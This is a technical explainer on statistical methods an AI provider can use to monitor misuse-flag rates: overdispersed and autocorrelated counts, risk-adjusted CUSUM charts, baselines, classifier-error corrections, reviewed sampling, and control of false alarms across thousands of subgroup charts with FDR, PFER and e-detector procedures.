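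Ban counts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and its next half-yearly figure was 690,000, well before the nearly eightfold rise of 2026. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals (about 3%) in the second half of 2025, and 42,000 on 398,000 appeals (about 11%) in the first half of 2026. Some appeals concern bans from an earlier period, but a threefold rise in the success rate of appeals suggests that the company was banning a different sort of account, or banning on weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company warned investors about the effect of tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules.

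### Days that vary more than Poisson

*Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) points out that the standard Shewhart limits for counts assume a variance equal to the mean. Statisticians call counts overdispersed when their variance is larger than the mean.

Daily flag counts can be overdispersed because flags arrive in clumps. If every flagged account gets exactly two flags in a day, the variance of the daily count is twice its mean. Counts can also be overdispersed because the underlying rate varies from day to day. If that rate averages 100 flags with a standard deviation of 10%, or 10 flags, its variation adds 10² = 100 to the variance of the count, which again doubles it.

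Doubling the variance raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 14, so the usual limit of 130 is only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under the negative binomial distribution, the usual model for overdispersed counts, the invented provider's chart then gives a false alarm about every 49 days instead of every 580. Raising the limit to 145 brings the average time between false alarms back to about 600 days, but the chart then takes an average of 18 days to detect a rise from 100 to 120, compared with 6 for the original chart.

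More traffic makes this worse. A 10% variation barely affects a series with 5 flags a day, raising its variance from 5 to 5.25. At 10,000 flags a day, the variance is 101 times the Poisson value, and the count would exceed the usual upper limit on about 38% of days. A large provider that uses Poisson limits on its totals would therefore get so many false alarms that it would probably stop looking at them.

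The usual remedy is David Laney's chart, which widens the limits to match the variation in the data. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the steps. The analyst expresses each day's rate as a number of theoretical standard deviations from the mean. The analyst then averages the absolute differences between successive days' values and divides by 1.128 to get a multiplier for the width of the limits. If the variance is twice the Poisson value, the multiplier is about 1.4.

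Correcting for overdispersion can change the conclusions substantially. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals on national audit data and estimated an overdispersion factor of 4.39. Several hospitals looked like outliers before the correction, but afterwards there was one alert and one hospital that did better than expected.

Laney's method assumes that successive days are independent. Flag counts may well be autocorrelated, meaning that one day with a high count tends to follow another, because a news story or a popular jailbreak lasts more than a day. Neighbouring days then differ less than days picked at random, so the method underestimates the variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive days, its estimate is only 71% of the true standard deviation, and limits meant to be three standard deviations wide are only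 2.1 wide. About one day in 59 would exceed the upper limit by chance, instead of one in 740.

Setting the limits correctly slows detection. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) studied a chart for the ratio of two measurements, with limits set to give one false alarm every 200 samples on average. With samples of ten and noisy measurements, the chart took an average of 4 samples to detect a 10% rise when successive measurements were weakly correlated, and 27 when they were strongly correlated.

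A weekly cycle is a predictable kind of autocorrelation. If the invented provider's flag rate is 0.11% on weekdays and 0.075% at weekends, the average is still 0.1%, but the ARL of the chart with a limit of 130 falls to about 50 days, and all the false alarms come on weekdays. A one-third rise at the weekend, from 75 flags to 100, looks normal. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) warns that Shewhart charts are poorly suited to data with strong seasonality or autocorrelation unless the analyst models these first.

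A separate baseline for each day of the week is enough to account for a weekly cycle. Slower patterns are harder to adjust for. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* adds the quarter to its model to allow for seasons and the year to allow for long-term trends. But if an AI provider adjusted for the year, it would also remove any rise in misuse that built up over a year across all of its traffic.

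### Adjusting for who is asking

Hospitals faced the problem of a changing mix long before AI providers did. If a surgeon starts taking sicker patients, more of them die, even if the surgeon is as skilled as before. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusts the CUSUM for patients' risk.

They used records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. From the first two years, they fitted a model that predicts each patient's risk of death from a score that doctors calculate before surgery. The predicted risks ran from 2.5% to 86%. If r is a patient's predicted risk and R is the rise in the odds of death that the chart is tuned to detect, a death adds

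ln(R / (1 − r + Rr))

to the sum, and a survival adds ln(1 / (1 − r + Rr)), which is negative. For a doubling of the odds, the death of a patient at the lowest risk adds 0.67, and the death of one with a score of 50 adds only 0.26.

Without an adjustment for case difficulty, one chart signalled that the trainee surgeons, who had been getting the easy cases, were doing unusually well, and another signalled that an experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared with the adjustment.

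The method of weighting also affects how quickly a chart detects a rise. Steiner and colleagues compared their chart with one that accumulates the difference between expected and actual deaths. With both charts set to an ARL of 9,600 patients, theirs took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while the simpler chart took 485.

For a provider that counts flags, the daily evidence becomes x ln R − E(R − 1), where x is the number of flags, R is the multiple of the expected flag rate that the chart is tuned to detect, and E is the number of flags expected from that day's mix of segments. On the day when the new coding product brought in 144 flags, a chart tuned to a 20% rise (R = 1.2) adds 6.3 to its sum if E is the old baseline of 100, which is almost enough for an alarm by itself. If E is 144, the chart subtracts 2.5.

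But adjusting the expected number of flags for changes in traffic mix can also hide real misuse. If the growth in one prompt category is itself the abuse, as when a spam ring asks for marketing copy, the model raises the expected number of flags to match. It seems safer to adjust only for account type and country, and to chart the volume of each prompt category separately.

Steiner and colleagues also explain that the surgical score leaves out the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries because it depends on the surgeon's own judgment, and a surgeon who exaggerated it would always appear to do better than predicted. Users can distort prompt categories in the same way, because they write the prompts. A scammer who presents every request as homework for a security course puts those requests in a category where the provider expects many flags.

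### Baselines that move

A provider could let the baseline update itself as the mix, the model and the classifier change, but like any running average, it could then hide a slow deterioration. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998) used a similar baseline for heart surgery in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, adjusting each patient's expected survival for the hospital's recent results. Steiner and colleagues object to such baselines for this reason.

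Suppose growing misuse raises the invented provider's daily average by one flag every five days, from 100 to 173 in a year. A baseline that averages the last 28 days lags the present by about two weeks, so the current rate is never more than about 3 flags above it. That keeps the rate below the break-even count of a CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise, so the chart would miss the entire rise unless random variation set off an alarm. With the baseline fixed at 100, and ignoring random variation, the same chart raises an alarm on about day 48, when the rate is up by 10%.

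A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. It never adjusts to harmless changes, so a successful product launch would leave the chart in permanent alarm. Provider staff can reset the baseline by hand once they find the cause, which takes work but forces somebody to explain each shift. A compromise is to leave the latest four weeks out of a moving baseline. In the example, the current rate would then be about 8.5 flags above the baseline, enough for the sum to climb.

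Baselines can also be too high. Steiner and colleagues ran a second CUSUM to detect falls in the death rate, partly because a chart for detecting rises loses sensitivity after a real improvement. A provider that has just banned a large spam ring should likewise lower its baseline so that its chart stays sensitive to new rises.

### Counting accounts and rescoring old traffic

Counting each account at most once a day stops a single script from causing an alarm and removes much of the clumping. It also loses information, since someone who produces thousands of phishing emails counts the same as someone flagged once for a dark short story. A banned user who opens ten accounts still counts ten times.

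The share of accounts flagged also depends on how much people use the service. At a flag rate of 0.1% per conversation, an account with 5 conversations a week has a 0.5% chance of at least one flag, and an account with 10 has a 1% chance. If existing users start using the service more, the share of flagged accounts rises even if the rate per conversation stays the same. For example, OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods keep changing.

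When a provider changes its classifier, the best fix is to run the new one over stored conversations and recalculate the baseline. If the provider has deleted those conversations, it can run both classifiers side by side for two weeks. The invented provider would collect about 1,400 flags from the new classifier in that time, giving the new baseline a standard error of about 2.7%. That is uncomfortably large for a chart tuned to detect a 10% rise. If the baseline is 5% too low, the sum no longer tends to fall on normal days, and false alarms become frequent.

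### Estimating the harmful-use rate itself

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with error rates estimated from examples that people have labelled.

The formula that corrects the flag rate for classifier errors is close to useless when misuse is rare. In the service with 145 flags a day, using the true specificity of 99.9% gives the true misuse rate of 0.05%. If the provider believes that specificity is 99.95%, the formula gives 0.106%, and if it believes 99.85%, the formula gives a negative number. Staff would have to review about 96,000 harmless conversations to know specificity to within 0.02 percentage points, and even then the estimate could be anywhere from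 0.03% to 0.07%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, also found that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect.

The correction also assumes that the error rates stay constant, but the provider needs to rule out a change in them. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) builds the correction into a chart for proportions, but it tests several assumed error rates because there was no way to determine the actual ones.

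*Counting the Uncounted* avoided the problem by applying the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, of which 78% were real cases. A provider can more simply have staff review the flags and chart only the ones they confirm. On a normal day, staff would review 145 conversations and confirm 45. The expected number of confirmed flags is p × sensitivity × the number of conversations, which does not depend on specificity. A fall in specificity to 99.8% would therefore add 100 reviews but would not move the chart.

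This remedy seems to give the most benefit for the effort, though it can't find the harm that the classifier misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model that checks the work of customer-service agents and found that it caught only about a fifth of known types of defect. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. A flag rate near zero from such a judge is therefore very weak evidence about the true rate.

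To count missed harm, the provider also has to review unflagged conversations. A random sample of 2,000 a day would contain one harmful conversation on average. If that rate doubled, a CUSUM chart set to give one false alarm per 1,000 days would take about 11.5 days to detect the change, according to Bourke's tables. Staff would review about 23,000 conversations in that time.

Few providers would pay people to do that, but language models can do much of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has done so daily for over a year on a content platform. The system samples risky and widely seen content more heavily and uses weights to correct for this. A language model applies the labels, and staff check the model against examples with known answers. The same daily sample is used for every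 country and content type.

Estimates from weighted samples can swing widely from day to day when the harm is rare. Suppose staff review all 145 flags and 1,000 of the other 99,855 conversations. The classifier misses 5 harmful conversations a day, so about once in 20 days the sample will include one of them. That conversation counts as 100, and the day's estimate jumps from 45 to 145. The long-run average is correct, but a Shewhart chart of these estimates would be a poor alarm.

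The flag rate can also rise because reviewers start labelling differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) covers a quarter in which the measured prevalence of nudity and graphic content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. In an explanation quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta attributed the increases mostly to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. A provider that reviews conversations should therefore mix in some old ones with settled labels to check whether its reviewers have become stricter.

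### Sequential monitoring with few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small reviewed sample with the classifier's output on everything else. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula, which for misuse amounts to

estimate = harmful share of the reviewed sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the reviewed sample).

If the reviewed sample contains too few flagged conversations, the second term corrects for it. As long as the sample is random and comes from the same period as the rest, the estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is. A bad classifier only makes the estimate less precise, and the provider chooses λ to limit that loss. For the classifier with 145 flags a day, the best λ reduces the variance by about 28%. The provider still has to review many conversations, but 2,000 reviews give the precision that would otherwise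 take about 2,800.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned such estimates into an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Each period, their method combines a few true labels with synthetic ones from another model and raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the average error rate exceeds the baseline by a set tolerance. It limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm (to 25% in most of their experiments) and makes no assumption about the quality of the synthetic labels.

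In one test they monitored a small language model with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step, and began adding harder questions at step 200. The true error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the true labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied the synthetic labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The gain is modest, as expected from the variance arithmetic.

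The method also averages over all the time since monitoring began, which is a bigger drawback for a provider. If the tolerance is half the baseline rate and misuse doubles after a quiet year, the doubling would have to last another year before the average increase exceeded the tolerance. Restarting the average regularly would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Some methods don't need labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks how much models disagree about new data, with a guarantee that depends on assumptions about how the data change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) applies classical control charts to the same problem at American Express. Both methods look for a model that has stopped working well. They could help a provider decide whether to trust its classifier,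 but they wouldn't measure misuse. In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a label-free monitor never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies when to label conversations. Suppose a provider can review only a fraction b of its conversations and chooses them using only past reviews. Cao proves that, in the worst case, the provider must wait about 1/b conversations for its next label, on top of the time it needs to collect evidence. At b = 1%, that is 100 conversations. The invented provider handles that many in a minute and a half, but its smallest segments take four days to handle 100.

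A rule can avoid the wait by watching the inputs, which requires no labelling, and labelling every case when they shift. Only the labels can raise the alarm, so a change in the inputs alone never counts as harm. Cao tested this on models trained to predict income and travel time from Californian census data and then used in other states. On the income task with a 1% labelling budget, the input-watching rule detected harmful shifts in roughly 1,000 to 2,000 cases, while the best rule based on past labels took about 3.5 times as long. With a 0.2% budget, the rule based on past labels took 12 to 13 times as long.

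The rule fails when the error rate rises but the inputs look the same. In the hardest such test, it missed the rise in all 500 runs, while a rule based on past labels missed it in only 2. The rule also requests many labels when the inputs shift harmlessly. The income model made fewer errors in Washington, DC, than in California, but the rule requested more than 99% of the labels because the inputs looked different.

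A provider could use its flag chart in the same way, to decide when to review more conversations, and raise an alarm about misuse only if the reviews confirm it. A product launch would trigger many unnecessary reviews, and some random reviews would have to continue on quiet days to catch what the classifier misses. Cao's models also made errors in more than a tenth of cases. When only 0.05% of conversations are harmful, each review provides far less information, so most of the delay would come from collecting enough reviews.

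## How many false alarms do thousands of subgroup charts raise, and which error rate can be limited?

Every alarm on a flag chart takes up staff time if staff have to review conversations to find out whether misuse has risen. This hardly matters with one chart, but the invented provider has 5,166 (21 countries × 6 account types × 41 categories, counting "all" as an extra one of each).

Suppose each series has a CUSUM chart with an ARL of 1,000 days, and staff restart a chart after every alarm. In the long run, each chart gives a false alarm about one day in 1,000, so the provider can expect about five a day, or about 36 a week and nearly 1,900 a year. The first weeks would bring fewer false alarms because every sum starts at zero. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) states more generally that setting an ARL for each stream approximately fixes the average number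 of false alarms across all the streams in a given period.

Shewhart charts could raise many more false alarms. If the 4,000 smallest segments raised an alarm at every flag, they would produce about 99 alarms a day, nearly one for each flag in the whole service. Requiring two flags on the same day would cut this to about 1.2 a day. The estimate of five false alarms a day is also too low if the counts are overdispersed. In the earlier example, overdispersion cut the ARL of the chart for the total from 580 days to 49.

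### Alarms that come together

Each conversation belongs to eight of these series: the total, its country, its account type, its category, the three pairs, and the full combination. A chance cluster of flags among free accounts in Brazil asking for marketing copy therefore raises eight charts at once. If flags are independent, the correlation between a segment's count and the count of a larger group containing it is the square root of the segment's share of the group's flags. An account type has a fifth of all flags, so its correlation with the total is √0.2, or 0.45. The correlation between one of the smallest segments and the total is only 0.016.

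Overlap changes how false alarms are spread over time, but not how many to expect. Expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related, just as two dice have an expected total of 7 even if somebody rigs them to always match. If the provider's false alarms were independent, only about one day in 175 would pass without any. If they always came in groups of five, more than a third of days would have none, and the rest would average eight.

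Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) measured this effect in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* by simulating tests on 1,255 genes, 125 of which really differed between two groups. Giving every pair of genes a correlation of 0.4 made the standard deviation of the number of discoveries about five times larger. A review team staffed only for the average day will therefore fall behind on days with many alarms.

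### Three ways to count mistakes

Suppose the provider sends its review team a list of changed series every Monday, and somebody later works out which reports were false. Four Mondays might look like this:

| Monday | Series reported | False reports | Any false? | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | No | 0% |

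If these weeks were typical, the three usual error rates would be:

- The family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability that a list contains at least one false report, would be 50%.
- The per-family error rate (PFER), the expected number of false reports on a list, would be 0.75.
- The false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of a list that is false, would be 30%, the average of the last column.

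An empty list counts as 0% false. Pooling all four lists would give a lower share, 3 out of 16 (19%), because the second Monday would count for very little.

Suppose the team has 20 hours a week for investigations and each series takes two hours. PFER converts directly into hours, since 0.75 false reports a week take an hour and a half to investigate. FDR is closer to a measure of how much the team can trust its list, but it doesn't limit the work. A list of 10 with 2 false reports and a list of 200 with 40 are both 20% false, but the team could finish only the shorter one in a week. Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004), in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, chose FDR for charts on 169 NHS hospital trusts.

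Under FWER, one false report counts as much as forty. That makes sense if a single mistake is serious, for example if every report automatically suspended a feature in some country. For ordinary reviews it seems much too strict. With an average of five independent false alarms a day, the FWER for one day's list is over 99%, and reducing it to 5% would require cutting false alarms about a hundredfold. Gordon and colleagues credit the statistician John Tukey with introducing both FWER and PFER in 1953. FWER never exceeds PFER, and the two are almost equal when both are small.

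When segments overlap, the FDR can understate the share of apparent problems that are false. If misuse rises only among free accounts in Brazil asking for marketing copy, the true rate rises in all eight series that contain those conversations. A list of those eight series and two false alarms is 20% false, even though it represents one real problem and two imaginary ones.

The provider also has to decide what counts as a false alarm when misuse comes and goes. In *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, Gandy and Lau (2012) let each chart keep running after an alarm, and a series stays flagged until the evidence of a change weakens. In their example, a change lasted from period 20 to period 60 and the chart signalled from period 33 to period 66, so the last few signals came after the change had ended. Their method can limit the FDR if "false" means that the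 series has been normal since the start, or since its sum was last at zero. The guarantee does not hold if "false" means that the series is normal today, which is probably what a review team would assume.

### What share of the alarms is real?

The share of real alarms depends on the false-alarm rate and on how often real changes happen, which the provider doesn't control. The next table compares the provider's 36 false alarms a week with a stricter setting that gives 2. It assumes that each real change sets off one alarm:

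| Real changes detected | Share of alarms that are real, with 36 false a week | Share that are real, with 2 false a week |
|---|---|---|
| One a quarter | 0.2% | 4% |
| One a week | 3% | 33% |
| Ten a week | 22% | 83% |

People tend to overlook this dependence, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works through the arithmetic for software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real intrusions, at most about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, even with time to investigate them all. No one had run experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

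The invented provider's team doesn't have time to investigate every alarm. In a week with one real change, it gets about 37 alarms and can investigate 10 within its 20 hours. If it picks them at random, it has a 27% chance of reaching the real one. Picking the ten with the strongest evidence would improve the odds, but in a week when nothing has changed, all ten would be false alarms.

### Why a finite ARL conflicts with FDR control

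As real changes become rarer, the share of alarms that are false approaches 100%, however long the ARL is. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if no series ever changes, any procedure with a finite ARL has an FDR and an FWER of exactly 1 when the provider reports at the first alarm.

Suppose no series has changed. If the expected wait for the first alarm is finite, an alarm must come eventually, because any chance of waiting forever would make the expected wait infinite. Every series on the list at that alarm is a false report, so the false share is always 1, and its expected value, the FDR, is also 1. The FWER is 1 as well, because the list always contains at least one false report.

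Dandapanthula and Ramdas give the example of a procedure that takes 10,000 observations on average to produce its first false alarm. Its false discovery rate (FDR) at that alarm is still 1. Waiting until five series have signalled doesn't lower the FDR, because all five alarms are false.

This is a worst case, and a provider that finds real misuse every week is far from it. But it means that no provider whose charts have a finite ARL can guarantee that, whatever its users do, at most 10% of its reports will be false. To guarantee a limit on the FDR, a provider has to assume something about how often real changes happen, give up the finite ARL, or restrict when it reports.

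Several methods limit the FDR on any reporting date the provider chooses in advance. For each series, Gandy and Lau calculate the probability that its sum would be at least as high as the one observed on that date if the series had not changed. They then report the series with the lowest probabilities. In *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, Lee, Chen and Li (2025) prove a limit that holds on every fixed date, including the one with the highest FDR.

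An FDR limit that holds on every fixed date does not cover the date of the first alarm, because that date depends on the data. When no series has changed, an FDR of 5% on a fixed date means a 5% chance that the list has any series on it. The other 95% of lists are empty and count as 0% false, which lowers the average. Somebody who waits for the first list with a series on it skips the empty ones and gets a list that is entirely false. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with 100 unchanged series, Gandy and Lau's method had an FDR of about 5% at each fixed date checked and 91% at the first report.

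A fixed-date limit is still useful to a team that reads a list of reports every Monday. With a 5% limit, the team can expect false reports on at most 2.6 Mondays a year while nothing changes. This limits how often the team wastes its time, but the team can't use it to judge how far to trust a list that isn't empty.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to allow more error the longer the provider has been monitoring. They call their measure error over patience (EOP), where patience means the expected monitoring time:

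EOP = the worst case of (error rate at the time of the report) / (expected time monitored until the report).

The error rate can be the false discovery rate (FDR), the familywise error rate (FWER) or the per-family error rate (PFER). Its worst case covers every possible time of change in every series, including never, and every reporting rule that uses only data already seen and has a finite expected wait. Examples of such rules are "report at the first alarm" and "report when three series have signalled or the month ends".

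If the EOP is at most α, any reporting rule with an expected monitoring time of at most B has an error rate of at most αB. The provider can therefore keep the error rate to at most q by setting α = q/B. For example, to keep the FDR to at most 10% over an expected 100 days, the provider sets α to 0.1/100, or 0.001 a day.

If nothing has changed, then at the first alarm the FDR is 1 and the expected time is the ARL. The definition therefore requires 1/ARL to be at most α, so the ARL must be at least 1/α, which is 1,000 days in the example. This is the average wait for the first false alarm on any of the 5,166 charts, while the earlier 1,000 days applied to each chart separately. To achieve the same wait by tightening every chart equally, the provider would need an ARL of about 5 million days, or 14,000 years, on each one. The safe CUSUM threshold would rise only from 6.9 to 15.5.

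An EOP limit also applies when some series have changed. Suppose the provider issues a report when five series have signalled, but only two ever change. At least three of the five signals are false, so the FDR is at least 3/5. With α at 0.001, the expected wait for such a report must be at least 600 days.

It also limits early false alarms, which can be likely even when the ARL is long. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a monitor with an ARL of 4 that raises a false alarm at time 1 with probability one half, and otherwise at time 7.

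Ramdas shows that an e-detector can't behave like this. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence whose expected value, while nothing has changed, is at most the expected time monitored. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart is one example. If the provider stops it at the first alarm or on day 50, whichever comes first, its expected value is at most 50, so the probability that it has reached a threshold of 1,000 is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. In general, the chance of a false alarm within t days is at most t divided by the threshold.

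Ramdas describes a "clock" that adds to the permitted error according to a quantity other than days, such as the number of samples collected. A provider with growing traffic could count conversations, so that the permitted error grows faster in busy weeks.

The weakness of EOP is that its limit on FDR loosens over time. At 0.001 a day, the limit is 10% at 100 days, 50% at 500 days and 100%, which is no limit, from 1,000 days on. To keep the FDR below 10% for three years, the provider would need a system-wide ARL of at least 30 years. It could instead restart the guarantee every 100 days, but it should then expect about one period with a false report over three years, even if nothing changed. That is about one false alarm in 1,000 days, much the same as an ordinary ARL target.

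The guarantee also covers only the series on the list at the time of the report, and it assumes that each series changes at most once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that handling repeated changes would require accounting for errors across successive decisions. Spam rings return after bans, so an AI provider would face this problem almost immediately.

### A weekly budget or no false alarms

A simpler choice is to decide how many false alarms the team can handle in a week. Two false alarms would take four of its 20 hours. Dividing two a week equally among 5,166 charts gives each chart an ARL of 2,583 weeks, or about 50 years.

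Gordon and colleagues argue for this kind of budget in genetics, where researchers often test thousands of genes at once. The standard way to divide a permitted error equally among tests is the Bonferroni method, which many researchers consider too strict. Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the habit of limiting the probability of any mistake to around 5%. If the limit is instead on the expected number of mistakes, it can be 0.6, 2 or 10. With m tests and a budget of γ, each unchanged series has a probability of at most γ/m of a false report, so the expected number of false reports is at most γ. This doesn't require the series to be independent, so the limit holds even when segments overlap.

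The provider could divide the budget unequally. It could allow one false alarm a week across the 66 largest series (the total and the series for each single country, account type or category), giving each an ARL of 66 weeks. The other 5,100 series would share the second weekly false alarm, with an ARL of about 98 years each. This seems sensible because charts of the small series would be slow to detect a rise even with a generous budget.

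A budget may also produce a steadier workload than FDR control. Gordon and colleagues set the Bonferroni method and the usual FDR procedure to have the same average FDR, and the number of discoveries varied less under Bonferroni. With correlated genes, both methods made the same number of discoveries in 331 of 500 runs. In the other runs, Bonferroni usually found slightly more, but the FDR procedure sometimes found far more.

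The drawback is that the budget doesn't adjust to the number of real changes. In a week with 40 real changes, a team would accept four false reports to find a few more of them, and an FDR limit of 10% would allow roughly that. In a week with no real changes, the budget still allows two false reports, and every report is false. If real changes come once a quarter, only about 4% of alarms are real, and Axelsson's worry about staff ignoring alarms applies even though they have plenty of time to check them.

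Dandapanthula and Ramdas' measure comes close to a weekly budget when the error rate is PFER. With a limit of 2/7 a day, the expected number of false series on the list is at most two after a week and four after two weeks. A PFER limit is still useful above 1, unlike a limit on FDR or FWER, and it holds when the provider reports at the first alarm. But the measure counts the false series on the list at the time of the report, while the team's hours depend on all the alarms during the week.

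A provider can instead choose strict control, which gives up the finite ARL. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that the provider can then keep the FDR below 5% whenever it reports, with at most a 5% chance of ever making a false report if nothing changes. To do this, the provider replaces each e-detector with an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 while nothing has changed, however long the monitoring lasts.

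The drawback is slower detection of late changes. An e-process must divide a fixed starting weight among all the days on which a change might begin. One option is to give day j a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)), which is one half for day 1 and about one in a million for day 1,000. The evidence for a rise that begins on day 1,000 may therefore have to grow a million times larger to reach the same threshold, which adds 13.8 on the logarithmic scale of a CUSUM. For a 20% rise in the invented provider's total, the evidence grows by 1.88 a day on that scale, so detection takes about 7 extra days. For a series that doubles from 1 flag a day to 2, it takes about five extra weeks.

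The extra delay grows the longer the provider monitors. Halme and Koivunen describe the same problem in earlier methods with strict FDR control, which raise their thresholds over time and so are slow to detect late changes.

Strict control makes little sense for routine reviews, because it lets a fraud run for five more weeks to save the team the two hours a false alarm takes. It is easier to justify when a report leads directly to something hard to undo, such as withdrawing a feature from a whole country. Even then, the provider could use a weekly budget to decide what staff review, and require them to confirm the misuse before it acts.

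## Which procedures limit false alarms across many charts, and how much delay do they add?

Once a provider has decided which error rate to limit, it needs a rule for choosing which of the series on its 5,166 charts staff should investigate. The simplest rule raises every chart's threshold by the same amount. A more flexible rule lowers the threshold when many series look suspicious at once, and some rules also use a guess about how often misuse rises. All of them detect real rises later than uncorrected charts, by a few days in some series and by more than two years in others.

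### Building an e-detector

Dandapanthula and Ramdas give two rules that limit "error over patience", which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. Both rules need an e-detector for each series, which a provider can build from the same likelihood ratios that a CUSUM uses.

Consider a series that averages 1 flag a day, with a chart tuned to a doubling. For each day's count x, the provider calculates

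L = 2^x · e^(−1),

the probability of x flags at an average of 2 a day divided by its probability at an average of 1. A day with no flags gives 0.37, one flag gives 0.74, two give 1.47 and four give 5.89.

While the true average stays at 1 flag a day, L averages exactly 1. This average is the sum, over all possible counts, of each count's ratio times its baseline probability. The baseline probabilities cancel, leaving the probabilities at the raised rate, which sum to 1. L therefore works like the payout on a fair bet, because a $1 stake on a rise, multiplied by L each day, is still worth $1 on average after any number of days at the baseline rate.

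Nobody knows when a rise will start, so the bettor stakes another $1 every morning. The e-detector is the total value of all the bets:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) · Lₜ, starting from M₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts chart again. A CUSUM on the same scale keeps only the most valuable bet, so that Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) · Lₜ. Here are both over six days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
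| Flags | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ratio L | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 5.89 |
| All bets (Shiryaev–Roberts) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 2.41 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 101.5 |
| Best bet (CUSUM) | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 4.33 | 6.37 | 37.5 |

On day 6, the bet from day 3 is worth $37.50 and all six bets together are worth $101.50. If nothing had changed, the total would be $6 on average. No rule for when to stop can make fair bets profitable on average, as long as the expected wait is finite. The expected total at the time of a report is therefore at most the expected number of days monitored, which makes the total an e-detector. The CUSUM is also an e-detector, because it tracks the value of a single bet, which is never more than the total.

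### From 100 values to a list

Let K be the number of series and α the error the provider permits per day. The first rule, e-d-Bonferroni, reports every series whose e-detector has reached K/α. The second, e-d-BH, adapts Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure, the standard way to limit the FDR. It sorts the e-detector values from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr), and reports the top r series.

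With 100 series and a 5% limit over 400 days, α is 0.05/400 = 0.000125 and K/α is 800,000. Suppose the four largest values are these:

| Rank | Value | e-d-Bonferroni threshold | e-d-BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 450,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 266,667 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |

e-d-Bonferroni reports one series and e-d-BH reports three. If the top value were 700,000, e-d-Bonferroni would report nothing, but e-d-BH would still report three, because the third value is high enough for a list of three.

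e-d-BH keeps the FDR at or below α times the expected time monitored. If N series are on the list, each has a value M of at least K/(αN), so 1/N is at most αM/K. Each false report adds 1/N to the false share of the list, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the values of all the unchanged series. There are at most K of these, and each value averages at most the expected time monitored, which gives the limit on the FDR. For e-d-Bonferroni, the same argument limits the expected number of false reports, the PFER.

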